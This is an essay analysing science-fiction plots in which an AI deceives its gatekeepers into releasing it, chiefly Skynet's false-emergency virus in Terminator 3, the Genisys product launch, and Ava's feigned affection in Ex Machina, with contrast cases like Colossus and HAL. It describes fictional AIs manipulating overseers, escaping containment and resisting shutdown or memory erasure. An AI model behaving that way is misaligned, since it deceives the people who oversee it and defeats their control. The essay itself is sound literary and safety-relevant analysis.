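# Science-fiction stories in which an AI deceives people into releasing it

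## What counts as a story of deceptive release

In the 2003 film *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines*, the American military switches on Skynet, an artificial intelligence (AI) built for defence, to stop a computer virus invading servers around the world. The virus turns out to be Skynet itself, which launches a nuclear war once it is active.

The film is the best-known example of a plot that recurs in science fiction. People keep a machine under some form of restraint, the machine misleads them, and they free it themselves. *Deceptive release* is a convenient name for this. A story contains a deceptive release when it meets four conditions:

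- Something restrains the AI, so that it cannot act freely.
- Some person or organisation has the power to lift the restraint.
- The AI causes that person or organisation to believe something false.
- They free the AI because of the false belief.

*Restraint* can mean a locked room, the lack of a network connection, or a rule that the AI's makers built in and it cannot break. An AI that nobody has switched on yet is also under restraint, as Skynet is until the military activates it. The *gatekeeper* is whoever can lift the restraint. In fiction this is often the inventor or a general, but it can be a whole government, and a gatekeeper need not understand the machine at all.

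Many of the machines in these stories are *superintelligences*, AIs that far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018), a study of how popular culture pictures AI, describes how futurologists use the word "singularity" for a near future in which such an intelligence outstrips human thinking. In a story, superintelligence gives the characters a reason to lock the machine up and the audience a reason to believe that it could talk its way out. The four conditions do not require it, though, since a fairly stupid machine could fool a tired guard.

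An AI can deceive people without a spoken lie, by staging an event or by behaving well for long enough that they draw the wrong conclusion about it. A story counts if the AI caused a false belief and the gatekeeper would not have released it without that belief. This is hard to judge in some stories, because a gatekeeper under pressure usually has more than one reason to act.

A story can meet the conditions whether or not the AI deserves to be free. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot wins a young man's help against an inventor who keeps her in what Goode calls cruel incarceration. A viewer can take her side and still agree that she used deception to escape.

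### Four films that fall outside the definition

In both *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), which Joseph Sargent directed from a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, and *Terminator 3*, a defence computer gains control of nuclear weapons and turns on the people who activated it. The films differ in what leads to the activation. Charles Forbin designs Colossus to control the nuclear weapons of the United States and its allies, and the government switches it on as planned. The President wrongly calls it "the perfect defense system", but Colossus did not deceive him into believing this. In Jones's novel, Forbin voices doubts, and the President, glad to be rid of the burden, goes ahead. The makers seal Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains behind a radioactive moat to keep people out, not to confine it.

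A later scene comes closer. Colossus detects a similar Soviet system, called Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The lack of a link is a restraint, and the President removes it for his own reason, which is that he hopes to find out what the Soviet machine can do. When the two governments become alarmed and cut the link, each computer fires a nuclear missile at the other side's country, and the humans hurriedly reconnect them, knowing exactly what they are doing and why. The humans carry out the closest thing to a deceptive release in the film. Colossus has put Forbin under constant surveillance, so he and his colleague Cleo Markham pretend to be lovers. The computer allows them privacy in bed, which they use to plot against it.

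HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), certainly deceives people in some way. He reports that part of the antenna is about to fail. The astronaut Dave Bowman brings the part in and finds nothing wrong with it, and HAL blames human error. Kubrick leaves it unclear whether the report was a lie or a malfunction. Arthur C. Clarke, who co-wrote the screenplay, is more explicit in the novel he wrote alongside it. There, HAL has orders to hide the mission's true purpose from Bowman and his crewmate Frank Poole, and he fakes an antenna failure to interrupt a message from Earth about disconnecting him.

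HAL's actions don't release him from anything, because nobody has confined him. He runs most of the ship from the beginning, including the pod and the life-support systems that he uses to kill four of the crew. Goode describes him as a benign assistant who becomes a murderous psychopath, but HAL is no freer after that change than before it. Bowman and Poole plan to disconnect him, but they haven't yet done so when he tries to stop them by killing them. If he lies, he does so to keep the freedom he already has.

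*Demon Seed* (1977) falls just short of being a story of deceptive release, because nobody is deceived into freeing the AI. The computer Proteus IV asks its creator, the scientist Alex Harris, for a new terminal so that it can study human beings, and he refuses. When it demands to know when he will let it "out of this box", he switches off the communications link. Proteus then restarts itself, finds a free terminal in Harris's house and takes over the household machines from there. The Turner Classic Movies entry on the film attributes this to an urge to escape isolation in the laboratory. *Demon Seed (1977)*, an entry on a University of Southern California site, describes the same order of events, in which Proteus tries to break its physical constraints, fails, and travels through the network instead.

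Proteus does deceive someone later, to keep Harris's wife, Susan, trapped in the house. When Harris's colleague Walter Gabler calls to see how she is, Proteus shows him a synthetic Susan who assures him that all is well. Gabler leaves, but he is suspicious and comes back. Proteus had already freed itself by then, and Gabler never had the power to free it.

John Badham's *WarGames* (1983) is the hardest of the four to place, because its computer does plant a false belief in people who control nuclear weapons. WOPR is a supercomputer that runs war simulations for NORAD, the North American air defence command. Before the main story begins, many missile officers refuse to turn their keys in a surprise drill, so NORAD's engineers take people out of the launch centres and give control to WOPR. David Lightman, a teenager looking for computer games by telephone, then connects to WOPR without knowing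 what it is and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR fills NORAD's screens with Soviet missiles, bombers and submarines that do not exist, and the officers prepare to strike back.

The film would qualify if the officers had given WOPR its powers because of those screens, but they had already done so because they distrusted their own staff. Nobody lifts a restraint because of WOPR's false data. The false alarm pushes the officers towards retaliating against an attack that never happened, but they wait, and they stop believing in it when the bases supposedly under attack report that they are unharmed. WOPR then searches for the launch codes by trying one combination after another.

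*WarGames* also raises the question of whether an AI must intend to deceive for a story to count. WOPR has no plan to mislead anyone, since it cannot tell a simulation from a war. The four conditions require only that the AI cause the false belief, and the gatekeeper makes the same mistake whether or not the AI meant to deceive. Requiring intent would also make many cases impossible to decide, because authors often keep a machine's inner life obscure, as Kubrick does with HAL.

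### Other ways a machine gets free

The AIs in the contrast cases get free in different ways, which a plot summary can easily blur together. Proteus escapes by force, in the broad sense that it overcomes or goes around its restraint without anyone's consent. Colossus uses threats to make humans restore its link to Guardian, and they do so knowing what will happen if they refuse.

A release can also be accidental. In Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), satellites link the world's telephone networks, and an intelligence forms in the combined system. When people decide to shut the satellites down, the satellites no longer respond. Nobody chose to free an AI, and the AI could not have tricked anyone into linking the networks because it did not yet exist.

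Honest persuasion is the route closest to deceptive release, and the two can look identical from outside, since in both the gatekeeper willingly frees the machine. Colossus's request for a link is close to an honest case, because the machine says what it wants and the President has his own reasons for agreeing. In Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, also decides freely to restart him. Chandra traces HAL's breakdown to contradictory orders and later tells him truthfully that the crew's escape will mean leaving him behind to be destroyed, and HAL cooperates. (In the film version, the crew at first lie to HAL about the danger, so the humans deceive the machine.) To tell persuasion from deception, a reader has to know whether what the AI conveyed was true, and the gatekeeper may be unable to find out.

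Some cases are borderline. In "Headhunter", a 1981 episode of the British television series *Blake's 7*, an android kills its creator and puts on his severed head so that a spaceship's crew will take it aboard. The android deceives the crew to get something only they can grant, but it wants to get into a new place. Whether this is a release depends on whether being stuck somewhere without a ship counts as a restraint, and a reader who defines restraint broadly could reasonably include the episode.

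The distinctions matter because each route suggests a different weakness. People can build a stronger barrier against a machine that relies on force, and they can try to prevent accidents by designing and testing their systems more carefully. In a deceptive release, the barrier may be sound, and the failure is in the judgement of the gatekeeper, who considers the decision and then opens the barrier on purpose.

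Judgement also fails disastrously in *Colossus*, but a president who was more cautious, or who listened to his chief designer, could have avoided the error with the facts he already had. Deception is worse because even a careful gatekeeper may reason well from what the AI chose to show him and still release it. Thinking harder will not necessarily help him unless he also has a source of information that the AI cannot tamper with. NORAD's officers in *WarGames* have such a source, since people at the bases can report that no bombs have fallen.

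### Uprising stories and how common the plot is

Most readers will meet deceptive release as part of an older and broader kind of story, the *uprising story*, in which machines turn on people, whether or not anyone was deceived into freeing them. According to Goode, science-fiction futures in which AI begins to surpass human intelligence typically serve as settings for a machine uprising. He names Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* as the first science-fiction story of this kind. That may be too late, since an English novel of 1889, *The Wreck of the World*, already has sentient machines in revolt. Čapek's robots are humanoid servants who rebel openly and don't need to trick anyone into freeing them.

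Stories of deceptive release and uprising stories overlap, but neither category contains the other. *Terminator 3* is an uprising story that begins with a deceptive release. *Colossus* and *R.U.R.* are uprising stories without one. *Ex Machina* has a deceptive release but no general revolt, and only one machine escapes.

Goode sorts his examples by how they end. The machines rise up in *Terminator* and *The Matrix*, run amok in *2001*, and lose interest in humans in *Her* and *Ex Machina*. He finds that the rebellion films share a machine that becomes self-aware, rebels against its creators and goes beyond its programming. That pattern does not include a deceived gatekeeper. The machines in these films mostly start out unconfined, as servants, soldiers or ship's computers, and the drama comes from what they do with powers people openly gave them.

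Deceptive release is therefore a minority plot within AI fiction, at least judging by the films critics discuss most. Any percentage would be guesswork. Goode says his choice of films is selective, and he does not count plots. To get a usable figure, someone would have to choose a set of stories in advance and check each one against something like the four conditions. Because of border cases, the figure would still depend on how restraint is defined. A loose definition would include "Headhunter" and a fair number of other stories, while a strict one, limited to machines behind locked doors, would exclude *Terminator 3*.

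## How a false emergency frees Skynet in the Terminator films

Skynet uses the virus trick only in the third *Terminator* film. In the first two, which James Cameron directed, the American government openly gives Skynet control of the country's defences without being deceived, and Skynet attacks when people try to shut it down.

In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains in a few lines that people connected the defence computers to everything and trusted them to run it all, until the system decided to exterminate the human race. Shmoop's study guide *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes* quotes the phrase "run it all" and blames people who trust technology so that they don't have to take responsibility themselves.

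*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) adds dates and a reason why people trust Skynet. Cyberdyne Systems, the company that builds Skynet, first puts its computers into stealth bombers, which fly without crews and perform perfectly. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet, and the system goes online on August 4, 1997. "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense," the Terminator explains, in a speech that Fortune (2026) quotes. Skynet learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29. When the humans panic and try to switch it off, it fires missiles at Russia, expecting a counterattack on the United States, and three billion people die.

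The bombers really did fly perfectly, and Skynet was not yet self-aware and had no plan to hide, so their record did not win trust under false pretences. The attack on Russia comes closer to a deception, since the Russians presumably think the American government ordered it. By then, though, Skynet already controls the missiles and doesn't need anyone to free it.

The attempt to switch Skynet off also affects how viewers judge its motives. Commenting on lsusr's *Interview with Skynet* (2021), a piece of fiction on the forum LessWrong, Sammy Martin objects to the common joke that Skynet is malevolent for no reason. On Martin's reading, Skynet's makers trained it to defend itself at all costs, and it treated the shutdown as an attack. Martin calls this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the makers gave the system a different goal from the one they really wanted it to have. The films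 give much less detail about Skynet's training, but the reading fits the order of events in both and doesn't require Skynet to deceive anyone.

### The activation in *Terminator 3*

In *Terminator 3*, Skynet is freed through a *false emergency*, a crisis that an AI causes or exploits so that releasing it looks like the remedy. By the time the film starts, Sarah Connor and her son John have destroyed Cyberdyne, and the US Air Force has taken over the Skynet project. Lieutenant General Robert Brewster runs the project at the Air Force's Cyber Research Systems division. Skynet is restrained because Brewster has not yet connected it to the country's defence network. He is the gatekeeper, but he answers to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer.

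The film is mostly a chase, and the emergency builds in the background. Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *Terminator 3* (2023), a scene-by-scene review on a personal blog, picks out some of the early signs. Barcode readers malfunction in the department store where Brewster's daughter, Kate, is registering for wedding gifts. Later a cash register fails at a petrol station, and a new "super-virus" turns out to be affecting computers, phones and television reception. The virus seems to be only a nuisance until it reaches the military's computers.

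Nobody can find a way to stop the virus. The fan-written Terminator Wiki describes it as having no central point to attack and as growing and changing "with a mind of its own". The people fighting the virus take this phrase as a figure of speech, but in hindsight it is a clue that the virus has a mind, or is about to have one.

Skynet seems to be the obvious remedy. Once Brewster connects it to every military system, it can hunt down the virus wherever it is, and his technicians expect it to finish the job almost instantly. But Brewster doesn't want to hand over national defence to an AI, even for a short time. Defense.info's *The Future of War* (2019) explains that he isn't confident people understand Skynet well enough to let it near the nuclear arsenal. According to TV Tropes, a fan-edited catalogue of storytelling devices, he also privately wonders whether a system designed to think for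 itself could become a threat to humanity, a detail that apparently comes from the novelisation.

As the virus gets worse, the Chairman presses Brewster to act. Brewster warns that connecting Skynet will put it in control of the military. The Chairman asks whether Brewster will control Skynet, and Brewster says he will. He then drops the objection he has made all along and activates Skynet, although he has learned nothing new about it that would justify the change.

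John, Kate and a Terminator reprogrammed by the human resistance arrive a few minutes too late to stop Brewster. The base goes offline, and Skynet locks people out of their systems. People at the base only now understand that the virus is Skynet. The T-X, a more advanced Terminator that Skynet sent from the future, fatally wounds Brewster and turns the base's robots on the staff. According to the Terminator Wiki, the nuclear launch comes exactly one hour after the activation.

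The emergency is partly real. Military computers are failing, the country is exposed, and the Chairman is right that someone has to act. But he and Brewster are wrong about the cause, and so about the remedy, because they think the virus and Skynet are two different things. Brewster would have had every reason to keep Skynet disconnected if he had known they were the same, so the release depends on this false belief.

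It is harder to assign blame for the second false belief, that people will control Skynet. Brewster convinces himself of it under pressure and against his earlier judgement, much as the President in *Colossus* talks himself into trusting his new defence computer. But the belief also depends on thinking of Skynet as a machine in a particular place, which its operators could unplug. John Connor thinks of it this way too. After the activation he wants to destroy Skynet's core, and the dying Brewster directs him and Kate to Crystal Peak, a bunker in the Sierra Nevada. They find an old fallout shelter with no link to modern networks. Brewster lied to get them to safety. There is no core, because Skynet is software running on computers all over the world. While people mistook its spread for a virus, they had no reason to suspect that they couldn't switch it off.

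Brewster had no good way to find any of this out, because the virus was attacking the systems he might have used to investigate. John's party had independent information from their Terminator, which came from a future in which the war had already happened, but the crisis moved too fast for them to tell him in time.

### Whether Skynet plans the deception

Accounts of the film differ on how much of this Skynet intends. SF Encyclopedia's *Terminator 3* describes a plan in which the newly self-aware Skynet starts a virus "to trick the American military into granting it autonomy". Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek similarly calls the takeover an opportunity that Skynet creates with the virus.

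Terminator Wiki's *Terminator 3* makes a more cautious claim, that Skynet has been extending its control over the world's computers "under the guise of the virus". This disguise is a kind of deception, but the article doesn't establish whether Skynet expected the military to respond by connecting it. Skynet might have been hiding for other reasons and benefited from the military's response by luck.

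It is also possible that Skynet has no plan. On this reading, the supposed virus is Skynet itself, spreading from server to server as it develops. Computers fail along the way, and the people watching mistake the emergence of a mind for an attack by an unknown enemy.

The film's closing narration is the best evidence, and it favours this last reading, though not conclusively. In it, John Connor recalls that by the time Skynet became self-aware, it had already spread into millions of computers. If he is right, the spread came first, and SF Encyclopedia has the order of events reversed. A program with no awareness of itself seems unlikely to have set out to mislead a general about what it was. But John is piecing the story together afterwards and has no access to Skynet's thoughts. A system also does not need to be self-aware to follow a strategy; a chess program, for example, can set a trap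 without knowing what it is.

The case that Skynet planned its release rests mainly on how well events work out for it. The virus creates a problem that only Skynet seems able to solve. Skynet also had a motive to seek release. As a virus it could disable military computers, but in the Terminator Wiki's account it takes command of weapons only after it reaches the secure military network. A motive is weak evidence of a plan, however, particularly when the audience never hears Skynet's thoughts.

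The time-travel plot doesn't settle what Skynet was trying to do when it first spread, either. The T-X comes to the base on the day of the activation wearing an Air Force officer's uniform, and the reprogrammed Terminator expects it to help bring about the nuclear war. But the Skynet that sent it is from decades later, already knows how it came to power, and wants events to go the same way.

The readings also differ on Brewster's order. He tells Skynet to destroy a virus that is actually Skynet, so he unknowingly orders it to delete itself. If Skynet had no plan, *Terminator 3* resembles the first two films in that people try to kill the machine, this time by accident, and it defends itself. If Skynet did have a plan, the order was never a threat, because Skynet brought it about to get connected.

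Asking the writers might not help. John Brancato (2009), who wrote the screenplay with Michael Ferris, writes on his blog that the producers and the director, Jonathan Mostow, kept asking "What does Skynet want?" when they were developing a fourth film. Brancato thought the question was "kind of dumb", since an alien mind is by definition beyond human understanding. He and Ferris still tried out a motive in one version, in which Skynet foresees human extinction and destroys the world to save humanity as half-human hybrids. He was discussing a different film, so his remarks can't show what he had in mind for the virus, but they suggest he saw no need for a definite answer.

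Of the four conditions for a deceptive release, only the third, the false belief, could depend on Skynet's intent. As with WOPR in *WarGames*, causing the belief is enough, so *Terminator 3* meets the condition on any of these readings. If deception requires intent, the film qualifies if Skynet planned the trick, but not if the virus was only a side effect of Skynet's growth. If Skynet was merely hiding, the film is a borderline case, because Skynet meant to deceive people but not to get them to release it.

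Skynet may also fail the first condition, because a program that has already reached millions of computers doesn't seem very restrained. Part of it had evidently escaped before Brewster did anything, and the film never explains how. But Skynet was still partly restrained. It could interfere with the military's systems but not command them, and the firewall around the defence network kept it from the missiles until Brewster deliberately removed the firewall. The film therefore contains an unexplained escape followed by a deceptive release, and the release gives Skynet the power to start a war.

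### Where the virus plot came from

Cameron had no part in *Terminator 3*, so the idea of Skynet tricking people into releasing it was not his. Tedi Sarafian wrote the first draft after the producers hired him in 1999. Mostow joined in 2001 and brought in Brancato and Ferris to rewrite it. The three writers share the story credit, and Brancato does not say in his account who thought of the virus.

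His account shows how much the script changed before it reached the screen. In the version Mostow first sent him, nuclear missiles land near the Washington Monument and fail to explode. Brancato and Ferris replaced this with a much stranger first draft, in which a tiny robot bores into John Connor's brain and turns him into a secret agent for Skynet, who destroys the human resistance from within. The draft nearly got them fired. They then wrote a more conventional chase story, and decided that only ending the world in the last scenes could begin to justify making the film. Brancato never imagined the producers would accept this. Mostow shot some footage for an alternative ending, in which another Schwarzenegger appears in the shelter and prevents the war at the last second, in case test audiences insisted on it.

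That ending may be why the film uses a deceptive release. If the heroes were going to fail, someone had to give Skynet control of the missiles, and by 2003 the audience had seen two films about the consequences. A general who did it out of overconfidence would have looked like a fool. The virus lets Brewster share the audience's doubts and still make the fatal decision for a reason viewers can understand. This explanation fits Brancato's description of what he and Ferris were trying to do, though he doesn't give it himself.

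Cameron later returned to the series as a producer and co-author of the story for *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019). In that film's timeline Skynet never exists, and the threat is Legion, an AI that people develop for cyberwarfare and that then goes rogue. As in Cameron's first two films, people lose control of a weapon they built, and it doesn't have to trick anyone into releasing it.

### A product launch in *Terminator Genisys*

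In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet tries to get released through a product launch instead of a false emergency. In the film's version of 2017, Cyberdyne is about to launch Genisys, an operating system that will link all of its users' devices and is actually Skynet. Miles Dyson funds the project, and his son Danny designs it with the help of John Connor, whom the public has no reason to distrust. But Skynet has turned Connor into a machine and sent him back to 2014 to make sure that Cyberdyne survives and the war takes place.

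Skynet clearly plans the deception in this film. It chooses Connor as its agent, gives him a mission and places him inside Cyberdyne years in advance. Matt Smith plays Skynet as a hologram that talks to the heroes. Whether the virus in *Terminator 3* was also a plot or just an accident is open to argument.

Genisys is restrained because it hasn't gone online yet. It has more gatekeepers than Skynet does in *Terminator 3*, because a company must release it, customers must install it and the armed forces must adopt it. They all falsely believe that Genisys is ordinary software. They want it because they expect it to be convenient, so nobody has to frighten them into accepting it.

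A product launch also gives people time to think. In *Genisys*, the plan to build the system into the country's defences starts a public argument about whether humanity relies too much on technology. Some people rightly fear that such an AI could turn their own weapons on them, and the controversy puts Skynet's plan at risk. Brewster had the same worry in *Terminator 3*, but the virus left him only hours to act on it, and an anxious superior overruled him.

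*Genisys* contains only an attempted deceptive release. Sarah Connor, Reese and a friendly Terminator stop Genisys before it goes online, so the gatekeepers never complete the fourth step of freeing it. A scene in the closing credits shows that part of Skynet has survived. The film resembles an idea that Brancato and Ferris abandoned more than it resembles *Terminator 3*. Like *Genisys*, their first draft had a John Connor whom Skynet's technology had turned into its secret agent. The resemblance may be a coincidence.

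In the earlier television series *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles* (2008–2009), a shape-shifting Terminator called Catherine Weaver poses as the head of the company ZeiraCorp, buys a chess-playing AI known as the Turk and has her staff develop it. The staff don't know that they work for a machine. Because Weaver, not the Turk, deceives them, this could count as a deceptive release only if one machine can do the deceiving on another's behalf. *Genisys* raises the same problem in a milder form, since Connor tells the lies but acts on Skynet's orders.

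### Skynet's other deceptions, and an honest machine

In *Terminator Salvation* (2009), set after the nuclear war, Skynet is already free and uses deception to fight the Resistance. It lets the Resistance discover a signal that supposedly shuts down its machines. General Ashdown, the Resistance leader, uses the signal to try to open the way for an attack on a Skynet base in California. The signal instead leads one of Skynet's aircraft to the submarine that serves as his headquarters, and the aircraft destroys it. Skynet tricks Ashdown by offering a way to switch it off, whereas in *Terminator 3* it tricked Brewster into thinking that switching it on would save his country.

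Another part of *Salvation* comes closer to the definition. Marcus Wright is a murderer who donated his body to a Cyberdyne project before his execution in 2003. Skynet has rebuilt him as a cyborg with a human brain and heart and programmed him to bring Reese and Connor to one of its bases. Marcus doesn't know this and thinks he is an ordinary man. The Resistance captures him when it finds out what he is, and a pilot named Blair helps him escape. In Brancato's 2004 draft of this episode, the Resistance wants to dissect Marcus.

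Blair trusts Marcus partly because he is sincere. Skynet has deceived him as well, so he could pass any test of honesty and still lead Connor into a trap. Marcus is an awkward example of a deceptive release, because he has a human brain and Skynet itself gains no new freedom. Blair also turns out to be right about him. When Marcus learns what Skynet has used him for, he tears its hardware out of his skull and helps rescue the prisoners.

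The animated series *Terminator Zero* (2024) involves a restrained AI and a real emergency. Malcolm Lee, a scientist in Tokyo in 1997, has built an AI called Kokoro to counter Skynet. He keeps it offline while he and Kokoro argue about whether humans deserve protection, and Kokoro admits it isn't sure. He connects it when Skynet begins its nuclear attack.

Like Brewster, Malcolm has doubts about an AI but releases it during a crisis because he thinks nothing else can help. However, Kokoro did not cause the crisis or disguise its nature, and it has let Malcolm see that it might decide against humanity. Even if his decision is a bad one, Kokoro has not tricked him into it, because he has a fair idea of the risk.

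## How feigned affection frees the machine in Ex Machina and later films

In *Ex Machina* (2014), which Alex Garland wrote and directed, a robot called Ava escapes from a locked room mainly by talking to the young man who has come to test her. She seems to fall in love with him, and he opens the doors. The film is the best-known example of release through *feigned affection*, in which an AI fakes love, friendship or suffering to win the gatekeeper's help. It is also a hard case, because most of what Ava tells him is true.

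### Ava's week with Caleb

Caleb Smith is a programmer at Blue Book, the world's most popular search engine. He wins a staff competition to spend a week with the company's founder, Nathan Bateman, in a remote house that is also a laboratory. Nathan has built Ava and keeps her in a room that she says she has never left. Caleb talks to her through a glass wall while Nathan watches on camera.

Nathan wants Caleb to run a variant of the Turing test. In the usual version, a judge talks to a hidden machine, which passes if the judge takes it for a human. Caleb can see Ava's machinery through the transparent parts of her body, but must still decide whether she is conscious. Garland calls this "a sort of post-Turing test" in NPR's *More Fear of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence in Ex Machina* (2015). Caleb sees at once that Ava might talk about feelings without having any, just as a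 chess computer can make good moves without knowing what chess is. Nathan tells him to drop the textbook approach and asks how Ava feels about him.

In their second session, Ava complains that Caleb learns about her while she learns nothing about him. He tells her that he is single and that his parents died in a car crash when he was fifteen. Then the power fails and the cameras go off. Ava warns him that Nathan is not his friend and that he shouldn't trust anything Nathan says. When the power returns, she is calmly talking about books. Nathan later asks what she said during the outage, and Caleb keeps her warning secret, saying she barely mentioned the outage.

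Ava dresses up for Caleb at their next session, says she would like to go on a date with him, and tells him that his tiny facial movements show he is attracted to her. Caleb asks Nathan whether he programmed her to flirt. Nathan replies that she isn't pretending, and that she naturally has a crush on the first man she has met apart from her maker.

Ava later admits that she causes the power cuts by reversing the current through the plates that charge her batteries. In the fifth session she tests Caleb, catches him in small lies and asks what will happen to her if she fails his test. During another power cut she says she wants to be with him.

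Nathan then tells Caleb that he will build a new model after Ava, reusing her body but erasing her memories. That night Caleb gets Nathan drunk, takes his keycard and searches his computer. He finds recordings of earlier female androids, one of whom keeps asking Nathan why he won't let her out. Kyoko, Nathan's silent servant, peels back some of her skin to show Caleb that she is an android too. At the next session, Caleb tells Ava that he will get Nathan drunk again that evening, reprogram the security system and leave with her. She only has to cut the power at ten o'clock.

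Nathan hears the whole plan through a battery-powered camera hidden in Ava's room. He plays the recording for Caleb and explains that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape. He had given her one way out, which required her to understand and manipulate another person. Nathan had used Caleb's search history to select him as a decent young man with no family or girlfriend. When Caleb asks whether Nathan based Ava's face on Caleb's pornography searches, Nathan doesn't deny it.

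Nathan thinks he has stopped the escape. The doors in his house normally lock when the power fails. But Caleb had suspected that Nathan was listening, and the day before, while Nathan was unconscious, he had reprogrammed them to open instead. Ava cuts the power at ten, and the doors open.

Nathan knocks Caleb out and tries to force Ava back to her room. Kyoko stabs him, he disables Kyoko, and Ava kills him. She asks Caleb to stay where he is and covers her machinery with skin from the earlier androids while he waits. Then she leaves, and a security door locks behind her, trapping Caleb inside. She flies off in the helicopter that was meant to pick him up.

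### What Ava lies about

In *Ex Machina*, Caleb is right that Ava is in danger, whereas General Brewster in *Terminator 3* is wrong about the emergency he is responding to. Nathan is holding Ava captive and plans to wipe her memory, and viewers can check most of what she tells Caleb.

| What Ava tells Caleb | What the film shows |
|---|---|
| She has never left her room | Nothing contradicts this |
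| Nathan tells lies | True: he admits that the competition was a smokescreen |
| She causes the power cuts | True: she cuts the power at ten, as Caleb asks |
| Someone might switch her off | True in substance: Nathan plans to erase her memories |
| She didn't know Caleb had come to test her | Unclear |
| She would like to watch people at a busy junction | True: she goes to one at the end |
| She wants to be with Caleb | Doubtful: she leaves without him |

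Caleb hears about the threat to Ava from Nathan himself, so he doesn't have to take her word for it. In the dialogue transcribed in Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*, the threat doesn't depend on the test, though reviewers often describe it as the penalty for failing. According to Scientific American, Ava gets an "existential firmware upgrade" if she fails, and SF Encyclopedia's *Ex Machina* also describes her termination as the result of failure. In the dialogue, Nathan expects to build a better model regardless, and he doesn't offer to spare Ava when Caleb reports that she has passed. Since passing won't save her, letting her out looks like Caleb's only remedy, much as activating Skynet looked like Brewster's.

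It is unclear whether Ava ever liked Caleb. Nathan says she only pretended to, but a few days earlier he said the opposite, and each answer suited him at the time. Her abandoning Caleb is better evidence that she was pretending, but it isn't conclusive, since she could have liked him and wanted her freedom more, or changed her mind. Garland leaves room for a change of mind. He told Jazz Tangcay in *Alex Garland talks Ex Machina* (2015) that at some point the other characters give Ava a reason not to rely on them, so she feels she has to escape by herself.

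Garland also declines to say whether Ava has an emotional life or is "masquerading it". He lists this among the film's open questions in *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina's questions* (2015), an interview with Tasha Robinson. He says people often don't know why they feel or do something, but Ava would always be able to explain it. A human prisoner who needed a guard's help might half fall in love with him and never be sure how much of it was real. Ava, as Garland describes her, would know if her affection for Caleb was false.

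Garland cut a scene that might have shown viewers more about Ava. According to Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending*, it comes after she leaves the house and before she reaches civilisation, and it remains in the published screenplay. Far Out's *The alternate ending that was cut from ‘Ex Machina’* describes it as a look at how Ava sees the world. Without it, viewers can judge her only by her behaviour, as Caleb had to. Bleeding Cool's *Ex Machina Director Shares His Take on the Film's Ending* reports that Garland has since discussed a facial expression near the end that may be a clue to whether she is conscious. But even if she is, she could have been pretending to love Caleb.

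The film easily meets three of the four conditions for a deceptive release. Ava is under restraint, Caleb gains the power to lift it when he takes the keycard, and he does lift it. It is less clear whether he frees her *because* of a false belief. He has good reasons unrelated to romance, since he has learned that Nathan will erase her and has seen how Nathan treated the earlier androids. Nathan says he picked Caleb partly for his moral compass, so Caleb might have freed her without being in love. Ava begs for help only in the sixth session, when Caleb has already changed the locks, so her plea can't have persuaded him.

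By then, however, Ava has told Caleb that she wants to be with him, and he clearly expects them to leave together. She never explicitly promises this. When he says they are getting out that night, she asks how, and then agrees to cut the power. But she has talked about going on a date, and she doesn't correct his assumption. Caleb would hardly have opened the doors if he had known that he would end up locked in the house.

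Caleb's belief makes this a deceptive release if Ava meant to leave him all along or never cared for him. If she was sincere and decided to abandon him only in the last few minutes, he was wrong about what she would do, but she hadn't deceived him when he changed the locks. Deception seems more likely. Ava starts turning him against Nathan in their second conversation, when she hardly knows him, and Garland told Tangcay that he most likes how subtly she often drives a scene. But a viewer who thinks she was sincere can reasonably leave the film out of this category.

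Nathan and Caleb also contribute to Caleb's false belief about Ava. Nathan chose a lonely man, apparently gave Ava a face Caleb would find attractive, and assured him that her crush was real. Caleb is keen to believe that he is rescuing someone who loves him. The definition requires the AI to cause the false belief, but not to be its only cause.

Nathan knows that Ava is manipulating Caleb, but Caleb's own lie defeats him. In the sixth session, in case anyone is listening, Caleb says he will tamper with the locks that evening, when he has already done it. Nathan lets the plan run because he thinks the locks are still untouched. Ava therefore has to win over only Caleb, who deceives Nathan for her.

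### The film as a warning

*Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024), a study of films about AI, treats *Ex Machina* as a cautionary tale in which Ava's ability to deceive Caleb makes the dangers of a thinking machine clear. Baker's discussion is brief, but much in the film supports this reading.

Caleb knows Ava is a machine and has studied the theory of AI. He suspects that her sexuality is a distraction, like a stage magician's attractive assistant, and says so to Nathan. He also suspects that someone is staging the power cuts. Ava wins him over within a week despite his knowledge and suspicions.

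One reason is that Ava can read Caleb far better than he can read her. Nathan taught her to recognise and copy facial expressions using recordings he secretly took from mobile phones around the world. She can tell when Caleb lies about his favourite colour, but he cannot tell whether her affection for him is real. In RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue and taking over*, Paula Murphy, who has written a book on AI in film, puts Ava among the screen AIs that read human emotions and use them to escape.

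The test also rewards manipulation. In a review for *New Scientist*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth suggested that the film's real theme is whether Ava can make a conscious person feel that she is conscious. A machine could pass such a test either by being conscious or by convincingly seeming to be. Nathan's version is worse, because he hopes Ava will outwit somebody but also relies on containing her if she does. He uses a hidden camera to guard against her manipulation, but does not prepare for a programmer who has accessed his computer.

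One can accept this reading without thinking that Ava is evil, or even that she should be locked up. If she is conscious and Nathan has wronged her terribly, Caleb still had no way to know what she would do once she was free, and her suffering gave him very little evidence about it.

The film can lead viewers to cheer Ava's escape in much the same way that she wins over Caleb. Garland told NPR that it first presents Ava as clearly a machine and then gradually takes away the viewer's sense that she is one. He used sound to give her a "slightly nursery" quality, to make her seem innocent. Alicia Vikander, who plays her, decided against robotic movements and aimed for a perfect version of human ones.

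### The film as a captive's escape

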